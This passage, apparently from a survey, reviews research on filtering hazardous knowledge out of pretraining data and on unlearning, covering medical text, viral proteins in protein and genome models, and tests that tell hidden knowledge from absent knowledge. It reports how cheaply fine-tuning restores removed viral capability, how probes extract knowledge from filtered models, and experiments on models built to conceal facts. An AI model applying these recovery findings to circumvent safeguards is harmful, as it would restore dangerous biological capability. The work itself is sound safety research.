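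### A subject that small models can learn

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They write that they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Medicine has ready-made exams, and it is closely related to biology, which the filter should leave intact. If biology scores also fall, the filter has removed too much.

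Even medicine was almost too hard for the models. Those with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical tests when trained on ordinary web text, so the pair switched to a collection of educational web pages. Even then, only the largest models took the exams, because the smaller ones were too weak.

Medicine allows a more direct measurement than WMDP, because a medical exam tests the subject that the filter removed, while WMDP tests knowledge that is only close to the real target. But researchers then have to argue that weapons knowledge would behave as medical knowledge did. The filter was also fitted to the exams, since Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in their three sets of exam questions. The definition includes treatments, physiology, virology and immunology, but leaves out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy.

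They compared document filtering, which deletes whole pages, as *Deep Ignorance* did, with token filtering, which deletes only the medical words and phrases. The argument for token filtering is that medical content is spread thinly across the web. About 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, but the document classifier flagged only 18% of documents, and half the tokens in those were not medical.

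Token filtering has two versions. Loss masking keeps the medical words in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces each medical word with a placeholder, so the word never appears in the input.

### Medical text, exams and consumer questions

At the same level of damage to biology, token filtering produced a clearly higher loss on medical papers than document filtering did. But loss exaggerates how much medical knowledge token filtering removes. Each training step raises the probability of the token that came next and lowers the probability of the others. Under token filtering, "catheter" is never the target, so training only lowers its probability. The model will then assign the word a tiny probability even where it has learned roughly what the word means. A document-filtered model still trains on "catheter" in the pages that the filter kept, and learns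 to predict the word whether or not it learns what catheters are for.

The test text adds to masking's advantage because Rathi and Radford removed its non-medical tokens with the same labelling method they had used to train the token filter. The loss is therefore measured mostly on the kind of token the filter was built to find. They acknowledge that loss favours masking, so they added exams and free-response questions.

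Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) dealt with a similar problem in *Beyond Data Filtering* when they removed knowledge of biology from a small model. Before measuring the loss, they adjusted the model's general tendency to use each token. Without that correction, a model that had merely stopped using certain words could look ignorant of biology.

High loss is also a poor guide to absent knowledge because a model with high loss can relearn quickly. Rathi and Radford applied RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper, to unfiltered models. Before fine-tuning, these models' loss on medical text was about three times that of models trained with token removal. Yet at 1.8 billion weights, the RMU model needed only a thirteenth as much fine-tuning as the token-removal model to reach the baseline's loss.

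For the exams, the pair first trained the largest models on about 122,000 general practice questions. Accuracy on similar questions held back from training rose from 23% to 66%. Practice with the format had added only about two points in *Deep Ignorance*, but here the exams could not have measured a model's knowledge without it. After the practice, the filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and did not affect scores in other subjects. A cloze version of the tests gave similar results.

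Licensing exams are hard, so a model that knows only basic medicine can score near chance, just like one that knows none. Scores near chance also leave little room to compare the filters. The third test therefore used ordinary health questions like those people type into a search engine. The models wrote their own answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded each for relevance, coherence and correctness. The paper prints answers to five randomly chosen questions, and the table paraphrases three of them.

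| Question | Unfiltered baseline | Document filtering | Token filtering (masking) | Token filtering (removal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do doctors treat a clot in an artery? | Blood-thinning medication or surgery | Blood thinners and physical therapy | Calls the clot an infection and recommends "medications" | Recommends monitoring blood pressure |
| How does a cold differ from Covid? | Describes the symptoms and course of a cold | Takes "cold" as a temperature, then lists some real symptoms | Takes "cold" as a temperature, but adds that Covid is a virus | Takes "cold" as a temperature |
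| Can diabetic retinopathy be corrected? | Yes, with laser surgery or injections | Describes a lack of insulin | Gives diet and exercise advice for diabetes | Discusses therapy for emotional problems |

The document-filtered model scored near chance on the multiple-choice exams, but it could still name blood thinners as a treatment for a clot, so the exams missed some partial knowledge. Its written answers also show what kind of knowledge it lacks. A wrong multiple-choice answer looks the same whether the model has confused two drugs or doesn't know that a cold is an illness.

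The paper is inconsistent about how far the grades fell. Its text reports that token filtering made the answers four times less relevant and coherent, and ten times less correct. The caption of the figure with these results gives a factor of three for relevance and coherence, and up to twenty for correctness. The version dated 3 February 2026 contains both sets of numbers. "Up to" might explain the gap between ten and twenty, if the two versions of token filtering had different effects, but it does not explain the gap between three and four. Near zero, a large difference in ratio can also be a small difference in accuracy. If a baseline gets 40% of answers right, a tenth of that is 4% and a twentieth is 2%.

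The three grades overlap, since an answer that makes no sense can't be correct either. All the models did about equally well on general instructions, so the filtered ones could still write. But they did much worse on medical questions, perhaps because they had not learned the words in the questions. An open-book test like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would help distinguish missing facts from missing vocabulary.

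Rathi and Radford also looked for knowledge in the models with linear probes, the simple classifiers that Li and colleagues used on WMDP. The probes could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well in filtered models as in the baseline. They did much worse in token-filtered models at separating neurology papers from infectious disease papers. These models seem to register medical text as unfamiliar but represent little of what it is about. The probe results are better evidence of absent knowledge than the loss, because a probe does not depend on which words the model produces. However, they come from the smallest models, which have 61 million weights.

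That unfamiliarity can make refusal training more effective. When both models were trained to refuse health questions, the one with medical words removed from its training data refused them twice as often as the baseline, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere. Developers should measure knowledge before this training, because a model that refuses a free-response question leaves no answer to grade.

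### The 7,000-fold slowdown

The best-known number in the paper is a "7000×" slowdown for token removal in the largest model, against about 30× for document filtering. To calculate it, Rathi and Radford trained a series of unfiltered models of increasing size and fitted a curve through their medical losses,

$$L \propto C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the computing used in training. They then looked up how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss. The slowdown is the filtered model's actual computing divided by that amount.

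The 7,000-fold slowdown is easier to picture as a model size. Training data in this series grows in proportion to the number of weights, so training compute grows roughly with the square of model size. The filtered model, which has 1.8 billion weights, therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million ($1.8\text{ billion}/\sqrt{7000}$). For document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million.

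The smallest model in the series had 61 million weights. The figure of 7,000 therefore appears to come from extending the curve beyond the trained models, and its exact value deserves little confidence. The figure of 30 is more reliable because it lies well inside the measured range.

The curve also turns modest differences in loss into enormous differences in computing. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.05. A 30-fold slowdown then corresponds to a loss about 19% above the baseline's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to a loss about 56% above it. One number is over 200 times the other, but the loss has risen only about three times as far. (Some of that rise, as explained above, is a matter of vocabulary.)

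The 7,000-fold figure compares training on filtered data with training on unfiltered data. It doesn't measure the computing needed to restore the medical knowledge, because a person trying to do that would train on medical text. Glarou and Jaggi built their own token-filtered model with about a billion weights. It matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after 0.23 million tokens of fine-tuning, roughly 0.001% of the text used in pretraining.

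### Compute ratios for four other subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe GRAM, the method with removable groups of neurons from Anthropic's post, in full in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They also trained filtered models for comparison. Three of their subjects are papers on virology, computer security and nuclear physics, which are closer to the real concern than general medicine is. The fourth is code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language, as a stand-in for a specialised or private codebase.

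They report a compute ratio, which also converts loss into computing but does so along a single training run. If $s(\ell)$ is the step at which the unfiltered baseline's loss on a subject had fallen to $\ell$, then

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{s(\ell_{\text{model}})}{s(\ell_{\text{baseline}})},$$

where $\ell_{\text{baseline}}$ is the baseline's final loss. Suppose the baseline trained for 10,000 steps and had already reached the filtered model's loss on virology at step 6,000. The ratio is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means that the filter removed nothing measurable, and complete removal would give 0.

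Actual ratios are well above 0. In a toy experiment with children's stories, filtering out topics such as alien encounters left a ratio of 0.78 on those topics. With the four realistic subjects, a 200-million-weight GRAM model had a ratio of about 0.7 on the ones removed. This effect looks small next to Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown, but the experiments differ in several ways that push the ratio up. Each subject made up only 0.25% of the training text, so the baseline had learned little about it. The general data included research papers in the same format, so unfamiliar style did little to hurt a filtered model. Roland and colleagues also averaged the loss over whole papers, and in the example sentences they examined, the damage fell on a few specialised words. Rathi and Radford had cut most of the ordinary words out of their test. Their slowdown also compares finished models of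 different sizes, while the compute ratio uses unfinished versions of one model, so the two can't be converted into each other.

To check for hidden knowledge, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a fixed sample of 512 passages per removed subject, about 0.5 million tokens, and recorded the best loss it reached. In the children's stories experiment, which used a smaller sample, the filtered model and an unlearned model looked fairly similar before fine-tuning, with ratios of 0.78 and 0.84. Fine-tuning raised the filtered model's ratio to 0.87 and the unlearned model's to 0.98, which means the unlearned model recovered almost everything it had unlearned.

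In their experiments with the largest models, which had up to 5 billion weights, Roland and colleagues kept virology and removed the other three subjects. The evidence on removing virology comes from models with 800 million weights. In the larger experiments, the ratio for the removed subjects fell as the models grew, both before and after fine-tuning. They trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes.

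The trend after fine-tuning partly reflects the test's design, because the sample stayed at 0.5 million tokens while the models and their training data grew. For the 50-million-weight models, the sample equalled more than a fifth of the baseline's training text on a subject, compared with about 0.2% for the 5-billion-weight models. Large models would therefore probably look harder to restore even if filtering were no more durable in them. Roland and colleagues note this shrinking share. They say the budget represents "a limited adversary" and expect partial recovery with substantially more text or computing.

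### How much text undoes a filter

Other researchers count the tokens a model needs to match the baseline's loss, instead of fixing the budget. Glarou and Jaggi did this with medicine at several model sizes, and Shilov and colleagues did it with biology, using a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues compared ordinary filtering with their own method, which, like GRAM, confines a subject to a few neurons and then switches those off. They consider models this small unable to give meaningful WMDP results. The table compares Shilov's results with those of the Glarou and Jaggi model closest in size.

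| Treatment | Medicine, 224 million weights (Glarou and Jaggi) | Biology, 254 million weights (Shilov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12 million tokens | 85 million tokens |
| Stricter filtering | 0.18 million (token filtering) | 92 million (related subjects also removed) |
| RMU | 0.17 million (applied to the filtered model) | 13 million (applied to an unfiltered model) |
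| The study's own method | 0.47 million | 92 million |

The two figures for document filtering differ by a factor of about 700, most likely because the baselines had trained on different data. Shilov's baseline had trained on roughly 137 million tokens of Wikipedia's biology articles, and the test used more articles of the same kind. The filtered model needed 85 million tokens, about 60% as many, to match the baseline, which is roughly what one would expect from a model that started with almost no knowledge of biology.

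Glarou and Jaggi's baseline learned medicine from educational web pages, but their test used research papers. The baseline had therefore never properly learned how such papers are written, so a filtered model could match its loss by learning that style, while knowing much less medicine. Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning test has the same design. The number of fine-tuning tokens a filtered model needs to match the baseline's loss depends at least as much on how well the baseline knew the test material as on how much the filter removed.

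This matters for the twentyfold difference in *DETER* between ordinary filtered models and suppressed ones, which Glarou and Jaggi had also trained to predict medical text badly. The difference was twentyfold in their largest models, which had about a billion weights, but threefold at 113 million weights, fourfold at 224 million and fourteenfold at 521 million. Suppression took one extra training step in every 50 and added about 2% to the computing.

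All of these multiples refer to loss on medical papers. Glarou and Jaggi also tracked how much probability their models gave to the right answers on medical questions, and the advantage there was smaller. At about a billion weights, the suppressed model needed nine times as much fine-tuning as the token-filtered one to reach the target loss on medical papers, but after about 16 million tokens of fine-tuning, the two did equally well on the medical questions. The suppressed model was still behind the one with ordinary document filtering.

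### Slow learning as a property of the weights

Rosati and colleagues' converted models had already shown that slow relearning doesn't prove knowledge is absent. Glarou and Jaggi's other experiments suggest that suppression also makes the weights harder to train, since it hindered fine-tuning even in small models whose ordinary training data still contained medicine. The effect also depended on when suppression began. With the same filtered data and number of suppression steps, a 521-million-weight model needed 16 times as much fine-tuning as one that was only filtered if suppression began after 60% of pretraining, and 13.5 times as much if it began at the start. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their models hold less medical knowledge or organise it differently.

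General damage can also slow a model's learning during fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues' method left their model slightly worse at everything, so they compared it with a filtered model whose training they stopped early, at the same general loss. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the two learned biology at the same pace. The method's small advantage over filtering may therefore have come mostly from general damage.

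A developer can also make relearning slow on purpose, as *DETER* shows. This could improve safety by making misuse harder, but the relearning test would then be useless as evidence of what the filter removed.

### Larger models

Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown from filtering grew at every step up in model size, and Roland and colleagues' ratios moved in the same direction. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text, so losing one subject has little effect on it. A larger model, on this account, has already mastered those features, and more of its further progress on a subject comes from facts found only in the documents that filtering removes.

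Larger models also learn faster. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the fine-tuning needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million tokens at 113 million weights to 0.10 million at about a billion, although the larger model was pretrained on nine times as much text. Rathi and Radford likewise found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining. So a larger filtered model falls further behind its baseline, but it does not need more fine-tuning text to catch up.

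The same quick learning could eventually weaken filtering. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend may reverse in sufficiently capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses or from a handful supplied in the prompt. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion weights. The largest models in the GRAM study had fewer than that.

### From medicine to narrow hazards

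Medicine takes up a large part of the web, and Glarou and Jaggi's filter for it removed 20% of all training tokens. Biology made up 3.7% of Shilov and colleagues' training tokens, and they think even that is probably a larger share than a real target would be. Almost any test can detect the gap left by removing a fifth of the data. A filter aimed at a few hazardous techniques would remove very little text and leave the surrounding science in place, and a model might use that science to work out part of what was removed.

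The medical filter removed most of that surrounding science, including virology, immunology, pathology and human physiology, along with clinical practice. In that respect it resembles the broad filtering that Jerry Wei of Anthropic thought would harm scientists too much, not the narrow filtering that Wei said had little effect. The good results with medicine therefore don't contradict Wei's account. A closer comparison would be to remove one medical specialty, keep the others and see how much a model could still answer.

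Finding the right text is easier in medicine too. Rathi and Radford labelled medical words using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. It gave them 600 features related to medicine, but they doubt that such tools would offer enough detail in harder subjects. The models they used for labelling were also far more capable than the ones they were training, an advantage that a developer of the most capable model would not have.

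When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it removes more harmless text. Roland and colleagues tested a more extreme case with 400-million-parameter models, in which the filter let through the half of the training data that had no labels. The compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85, so the models had learned most of what the baseline had learned about them. Hazardous passages that are rare, or written in plain language, could escape a filter in the same way.

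Comparisons between methods are more likely than effect sizes to carry over from harmless domains to hazardous knowledge. Filtering left less recoverable knowledge than unlearning in medicine, biology and the four subjects of the GRAM study. *Deep Ignorance* found the same with material much closer to the real hazard. The size of the effect, however, varied widely even among harmless subjects, depending on the subject's share of the training data and what the baseline model was trained on.

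## Viral proteins filtered out of protein language models

Removing viral proteins from the training data of protein language models is closer to filtering real hazards than removing medicine, which is only a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Developers have done it for safety reasons, and researchers can score the models against laboratory measurements instead of exams written by people. In the best-controlled experiment, filtering made large models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations on viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins. But much of the decline was in one family of viruses, and less than $80 of further training restored the average score.

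A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 common kinds. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings, usually by predicting hidden letters. It outputs probabilities for amino acids rather than answers in English. Genome language models work in a similar way with the four letters of DNA. Evo 2, for example, learns to predict the next letter, which *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* compares to an ordinary language model predicting the next word.

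Two well-known models were trained without some viral data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents, according to Hugging Face's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues excluded from Evo 2's training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, as they describe in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*.

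### Answers from the laboratory

In a deep mutational scan, biologists make thousands of slightly altered versions of one protein and measure how well each works. Researchers can then score the same versions with a protein language model. If the model is trained to fill in hidden amino acids, they hide the altered position and compare the probabilities the model gives to the new amino acid and the original. If the new one is very improbable, it has rarely evolved at that position in similar proteins, and the change probably damages the protein somewhat.

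The usual score is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the model's ranking of the versions with the laboratory's. If there are $n$ versions without ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of version $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose a laboratory ranks five versions of a jellyfish's glowing protein by brightness, and a model gives the same order except that it swaps first with second and fourth with fifth. Four versions are each off by one place, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. An unrelated ranking scores about 0, and a reversed one scores −1.

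Laboratory measurements are a stronger criterion than a quiz. There are no answer options, so a model can't gain by choosing the longest one, and a model that only gives probabilities can't refuse to answer. The training data consists of sequences without the laboratory results, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The right answer also doesn't depend on a question writer's phrasing. However, the test covers only the proteins that somebody has chosen to scan, and the measurements can be noisy.

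### What Evo 2's low scores left open

Brixi and colleagues checked their data exclusion in two ways. Evo 2 had high perplexity on the genomes of the excluded viruses, and its predictions for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. They are rightly cautious in calling the second result "consistent with our data exclusions having the intended effect". A later commentary, *The time window before biological AI spreads*, makes the stronger claim that removing the sequences weakened the model.

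The exclusion may well have caused the low scores, but the scores alone can't establish that. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. Models trained on viral sequences often do badly on them too. Gurev's *Sequence-Based Protein Models for the Prediction of Mutations Across Priority Viruses* reports marked differences between these models' performance on viral and non-viral proteins. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* lists viral mutations among what large biological models still predict poorly.

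A model that predicts viral proteins poorly can still have learned something about them. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) studied the ESM family of protein models in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*. These models predict viral proteins less well than cellular ones, but a simple classifier can still identify the viral proteins from the models' internal representations. This knowledge is modest, like the filtered medical models' ability to recognise medical text.

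ESM3-open is a better case because its developers trained a comparison model with the same amount of computing but no filter. On viral proteins, the average correlation was 0.28 for the comparison model and 0.17 for ESM3-open. On other proteins, it was 0.46 for the comparison model and 0.45 for ESM3-open. A table of which amino acids tend to replace one another, with no information about any particular protein family, does about as well as ESM3-open on the viral proteins. The developers concluded that their model held essentially no information about how those families had evolved.

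If general rules alone can produce a score of 0.17, a model can reach it without having learned anything about viruses, so the baseline should be 0.17 rather than zero. WMDP's guessable answer options raise the same problem. The developers' conclusion is about evolution, though, and should not be extended to viral proteins in general. ESM3-open predicted the three-dimensional structure of viral proteins with an accuracy of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.60 for the comparison model. It could still do most of that task, presumably because viral proteins fold by the same physical rules as all others.

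### Further training of Evo 2

Two teams trained Evo 2 further on viral data to see whether its low scores would last. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, compared the released model with two further-trained versions. One had trained on viruses that infect humans, and the other, as a control, on viruses that infect bacteria. They then measured perplexity on twelve human virus genomes that neither version had trained on. Blind guessing among four letters gives a perplexity of 4.

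| Version of Evo 2 | Median perplexity on the twelve genomes |
|---|---|
| As released | 3.83 |
| Further trained on bacterial viruses (control) | 3.73 |
| Further trained on human viruses | 3.55 |

The released model is barely better than guessing. Training on human viruses helped a little, but the control improved about a third as much, and the difference between the two trained versions was not statistically significant. Black and colleagues suggest that the control may have improved because any further training repaired damage from a change they had made earlier to the model. The human-virus version reached 2.16 on the viruses it had trained on, but a model can achieve that partly by memorising them.

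They also tested whether the models could predict which mutations in one unseen virus have a particular effect. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen mutation with the effect above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The released model and the control did no better than guessing. The version trained on human viruses scored 0.59, and a specialised tool scored 0.8. These results support the claim that some ability appeared where there had been none, which is weaker than the team's conclusion that filtering can be circumvented.

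Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested Evo 2 against laboratory data on proteins from human viruses. Further training raised its average correlation with the data from 0.034 to 0.164. They counted negative correlations as positive, so a model that ranked the mutations backwards would have scored as well as one that ranked them correctly. They write that the further training greatly narrows the gap to models trained without filtering. But they compared Evo 2 with ESM-2, which reads proteins instead of DNA and learns in a different way, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the filter.

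Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that linear probes on Evo 2's internal layers predicted the effects of mutations about as well as the model trained on viruses, without changing Evo 2's weights. Evo 2's output had therefore understated what a user could get out of it. But the probe was trained on part of the same laboratory data. It may have combined general features of DNA with what it learned from those measurements, in which case the layers held no knowledge specific to viruses. A probe on an unfiltered Evo 2 would help to separate the two explanations, but none exists. The team also used probes to predict how dangerous a virus is, with data on only one kind of virus, and the paper acknowledges that performance on other kinds is untested.

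### A baseline for every size

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison between filtered models and unfiltered baselines of the same size. They trained models of the ESM-2 design from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and used four nested filters. The narrowest filter removes proteins from viruses that infect humans. The second extends this to viruses of all eukaryotes, the third to all viruses, and the fourth also removes non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones.

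Viral proteins are easier to filter out than text about viruses because databases record which organism a protein comes from, so the team didn't need a classifier to identify the viral ones. Few viral proteins are likely to get past a filter that also removes their close relatives, whereas a keyword list can miss web pages about viruses.

The team measured cross-entropy loss on proteins kept out of training, rank correlation with deep mutational scans (31 of viral proteins and 186 of others), and contact prediction. Contact prediction means identifying amino acids that are far apart in the protein chain but touch when it folds. The team trained a simple classifier to find these pairs from the model's internal activity, not its output. If filtering had affected only the output, as some unlearning methods do, contact prediction should have stayed the same.

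Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the share of predicted contacts that were correct by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million weights and by 2.8 at 3 billion. These small drops fit the structure results for ESM3-open. Correlation with the viral scans fell by 0.068 at 650 million weights and by 0.124 at 3 billion, but did not change significantly in the smaller models. Loss on viral proteins rose at every size.

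The effect of filtering grew with model size, as it does in language models. The filtered models still improved on viral proteins as they grew, but more slowly than the baseline. Between the smallest and largest models, the baseline's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, or 36% as much (95% interval: 13% to 60%). On other proteins, both gained about 0.23.

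For non-viral proteins, Maiwald and colleagues went further than most filtering studies by testing whether the change in loss was reliably smaller than a margin of 0.02 nats. They did this because a result of "no significant change" can mean that the test was too small to detect one. The change was reliably within the margin, and the largest at any model size was 0.008 nats. Contact prediction on non-viral proteins improved slightly in the largest models.

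With the broadest filter, the largest model's average correlation on viral proteins was 0.141. Other published figures imply about 0.26 for the baseline, so as a rough estimate, the filtered model kept a little over half of the baseline's correlation. If general rules help as much on these scans as they did in the ESM3-open test, the model may have kept nothing specific to viruses. This fits Maiwald and colleagues' finding that filtering hurt predictions of a viral protein's fitness more than predictions of its stability, since stability is probably easier to predict from other proteins.

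These results come from one model design and one training run per model. The small p-values show that the drop is consistent across proteins, but not that it would recur in a second pair of models. Training was also shorter than for the original ESM-2, and the gap in loss was still widening when training stopped, so longer training might have produced a larger effect.

### One family in the average

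The average drop of 0.124 across the 31 viral scans was concentrated in one family. Its six scans fell by 0.342 on average, which works out to just over half of the total drop, and the other 25 fell by about 0.07 on average. It was the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that any drop had occurred. In the loss measurements, the same family accounted for about 77.5% of the damage among families with enough proteins to measure.

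The headline drop therefore depends on which proteins laboratories happened to scan. With the same filter, models and average results, the drop would have been 0.16 if the benchmark had contained twelve scans from that family instead of six, and 0.08 if it had contained only one.

The imbalance probably arose because the baseline performed best on this family, with a loss of 1.05 nats compared with 1.64 for the next best, and so had the most performance to lose. Across families, filtering generally caused more damage where the baseline had done better, with a correlation of about 0.5 in magnitude. Maiwald and colleagues split each family's proteins into two halves, using one to measure the baseline's performance and the other to measure the damage. If they had used the same proteins for both, families on which the baseline had merely been lucky would have appeared to suffer more damage.

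A family may show no visible drop for any of three reasons. The filtered model may have kept the ability by generalising from other proteins. Alternatively, the baseline may never have had the ability, in which case the filtered model does lack the knowledge, but not because of the filter, and a better unfiltered model might have learned it. This is plausible here because ESM-2 models are weaker on viral proteins than other protein models are. Finally, the sample may have been too small to detect a real drop.

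The same imbalance probably explains why the narrowest filter was so effective. In models with 650 million weights, removing 0.11% of the training entries raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats, while removing 4.8%, about 42 times as many, raised it by 0.161. The narrowest filter already covers the group of viruses where most of the measured damage lies, so the broader filters added less to the average.

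When the team removed only some viral families, the damage at this size was largely limited to those families. Anthropic's narrow filters may have had less effect because text about weapons shares most of its science with ordinary chemistry and biology, whereas viral families have fairly distinct sequences.

### Restored for under 80 dollars

Further training on the removed families restored the filtered models' average performance to the baseline level. For the largest model, the computing would cost between $47 and $79, excluding the work of finding and preparing data. The cost rose steeply with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

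The broadest filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives, leaving the model with almost no knowledge specific to viruses, yet the model caught up after a small fraction of its original training. It already had a good general model of proteins, so it needed little further training to learn one more group. Its quick recovery is therefore not a sign that the knowledge was there all along, which is how a relearning test would normally interpret it. A low score on viral proteins can reflect knowledge that is truly absent and still be a poor guide to what the model will be able to do after further training.

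The average recovered after further training, but results on individual scans still differed from the baseline's by as much as 0.136, more than the average drop that filtering had caused. The extra training also slightly raised the loss on non-viral proteins, by more than filtering had.

Maiwald and colleagues also ran a test that resembles benign fine-tuning. They trained the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, and its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the baseline's original score. But the baseline also improved when given the same training and remained 0.091 ahead, so the gap between the two models shrank by only about a fifth. On a second set of viral scans, unrelated to the proteins used in this training, the filtered model closed 33% of its gap to the baseline's original score.

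The filtered model's score jumped without any viral data, but the baseline's score made a similar jump, which suggests that both models had become better at predicting mutations in general. Someone who tested only the filtered model might instead suspect suppressed knowledge.

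## Testing the tests on models whose knowledge is known

A relearning test can wrongly indicate that absent knowledge is hidden, as it did with the filtered protein models. To find out when a test makes this error, researchers try it on models that they taught the facts, models that they never taught them, and models that they taught and then trained to hide them. In the most careful of these experiments, ordinary questions could not distinguish hidden facts from absent ones. Tests that read a model's internal activity or retrain it could, but their results conflicted for models treated with real unlearning methods.

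### Scores that came back

Researchers began to distrust low scores when unlearned models' scores recovered. RMU, the unlearning method published with WMDP, had brought biology scores close to chance. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Łucki and colleagues gave an RMU model a little further training on material it was not supposed to forget. Its score rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Its margin above chance rose from 12% of the original margin to 95%.

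A model can't learn that much biology from so little text, so most of the knowledge was probably already in the weights. Some of the rise may have come from regained skill at guessing from the answer options.

Feng and colleagues warn that further training can also raise scores in a model that has no knowledge to recover. They used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, and a small model released before TOFU was created. After they fine-tuned the model on some of the questions, its accuracy on others rose significantly, although it can't have known anything about these people. The invented biographies apparently share patterns that a model can learn from some questions and apply to the rest.

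The scoring method also affects the measured recovery. Further training tended to restore an unlearned model's WMDP biology score when the model only had to pick an answer letter, but the score recovered less fully when it depended on the probability of the answer's full text, as in a cloze test. The difference was largest for negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that trains a model to make the answers it should forget less likely than they were in the original model.

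### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test in which the extra training can't teach the answers. They take a set of unrelated facts that a method was supposed to remove, split it at random, fine-tune the unlearned model on one part, and test it on the other. If the model has only learned to withhold the facts, fine-tuning should also bring back the facts it wasn't fine-tuned on. It can't do so if the facts are gone, because learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another. In a post about the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger describes the fine-tuning as a way to make the model "try" to answer.

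Their definition of removal is strict. Let $Y$ be the right answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had started in 1949 instead, the weights after successful unlearning should look no different, apart from the randomness of training.

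Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mostly on Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The methods were RMU; gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the unwanted text with ordinary training on other text; and training on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, fine-tuning brought the unlearned models back to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. These facts included the dates of twentieth-century events and the answers to a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions.

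The 88% is a ratio of raw accuracies, so it slightly overstates the recovery. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions after fine-tuning, an 88% recovery would be a score of about 62%, or 81% of the original's margin over chance. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which would count as a 36% recovery.

For their other main result, the team taught the model invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a rate that low is close to what complete removal would produce. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% when the team trained it on some and tested it on others. Facts taught by fine-tuning therefore seem easier to remove than facts from pretraining, which is a reason for caution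 about experiments that use only invented facts.

Deeb and Roger checked that their test could find hidden knowledge by building a model that had some. They taught it birthdays with the upper half of its layers frozen (kept from changing), then applied unlearning with the lower half frozen, so the lower layers kept what they had learned. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and the test brought it back to 83%.

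A model could still pass the test while hiding knowledge. If it hid each fact in a different part of the network, training it on some facts might not recover the others. The test also needs facts that can't be inferred from one another, so it can't assess a broad skill such as programming.

### Known, hidden and never taught

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) extended the idea of frozen layers to test the tests themselves. The experiment used 156 invented people, each born in one of 12 cities. Kaleem taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birthplaces of 108 people, then tried to make the models forget 48 of those. The 48 people whom no model learned about were a control group.

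For comparison, Kaleem trained reference models in the same way but without the 48 people to be forgotten. Kaleem also made models that retain the facts without stating them, by applying NPO with the lower layers frozen. The frozen layers produce the same output for every prompt as before unlearning, so they still encode the cities whatever the model answers.

Three tools went beyond asking questions:

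- A linear probe tries to read the city off the model's activations. Kaleem tested it only on people whose prompts it had not been trained on.
- The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there.
- The relearning gain follows Deeb and Roger's design. Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the forgotten people and measured the improvement on the other half, with training on the control group as a comparison.

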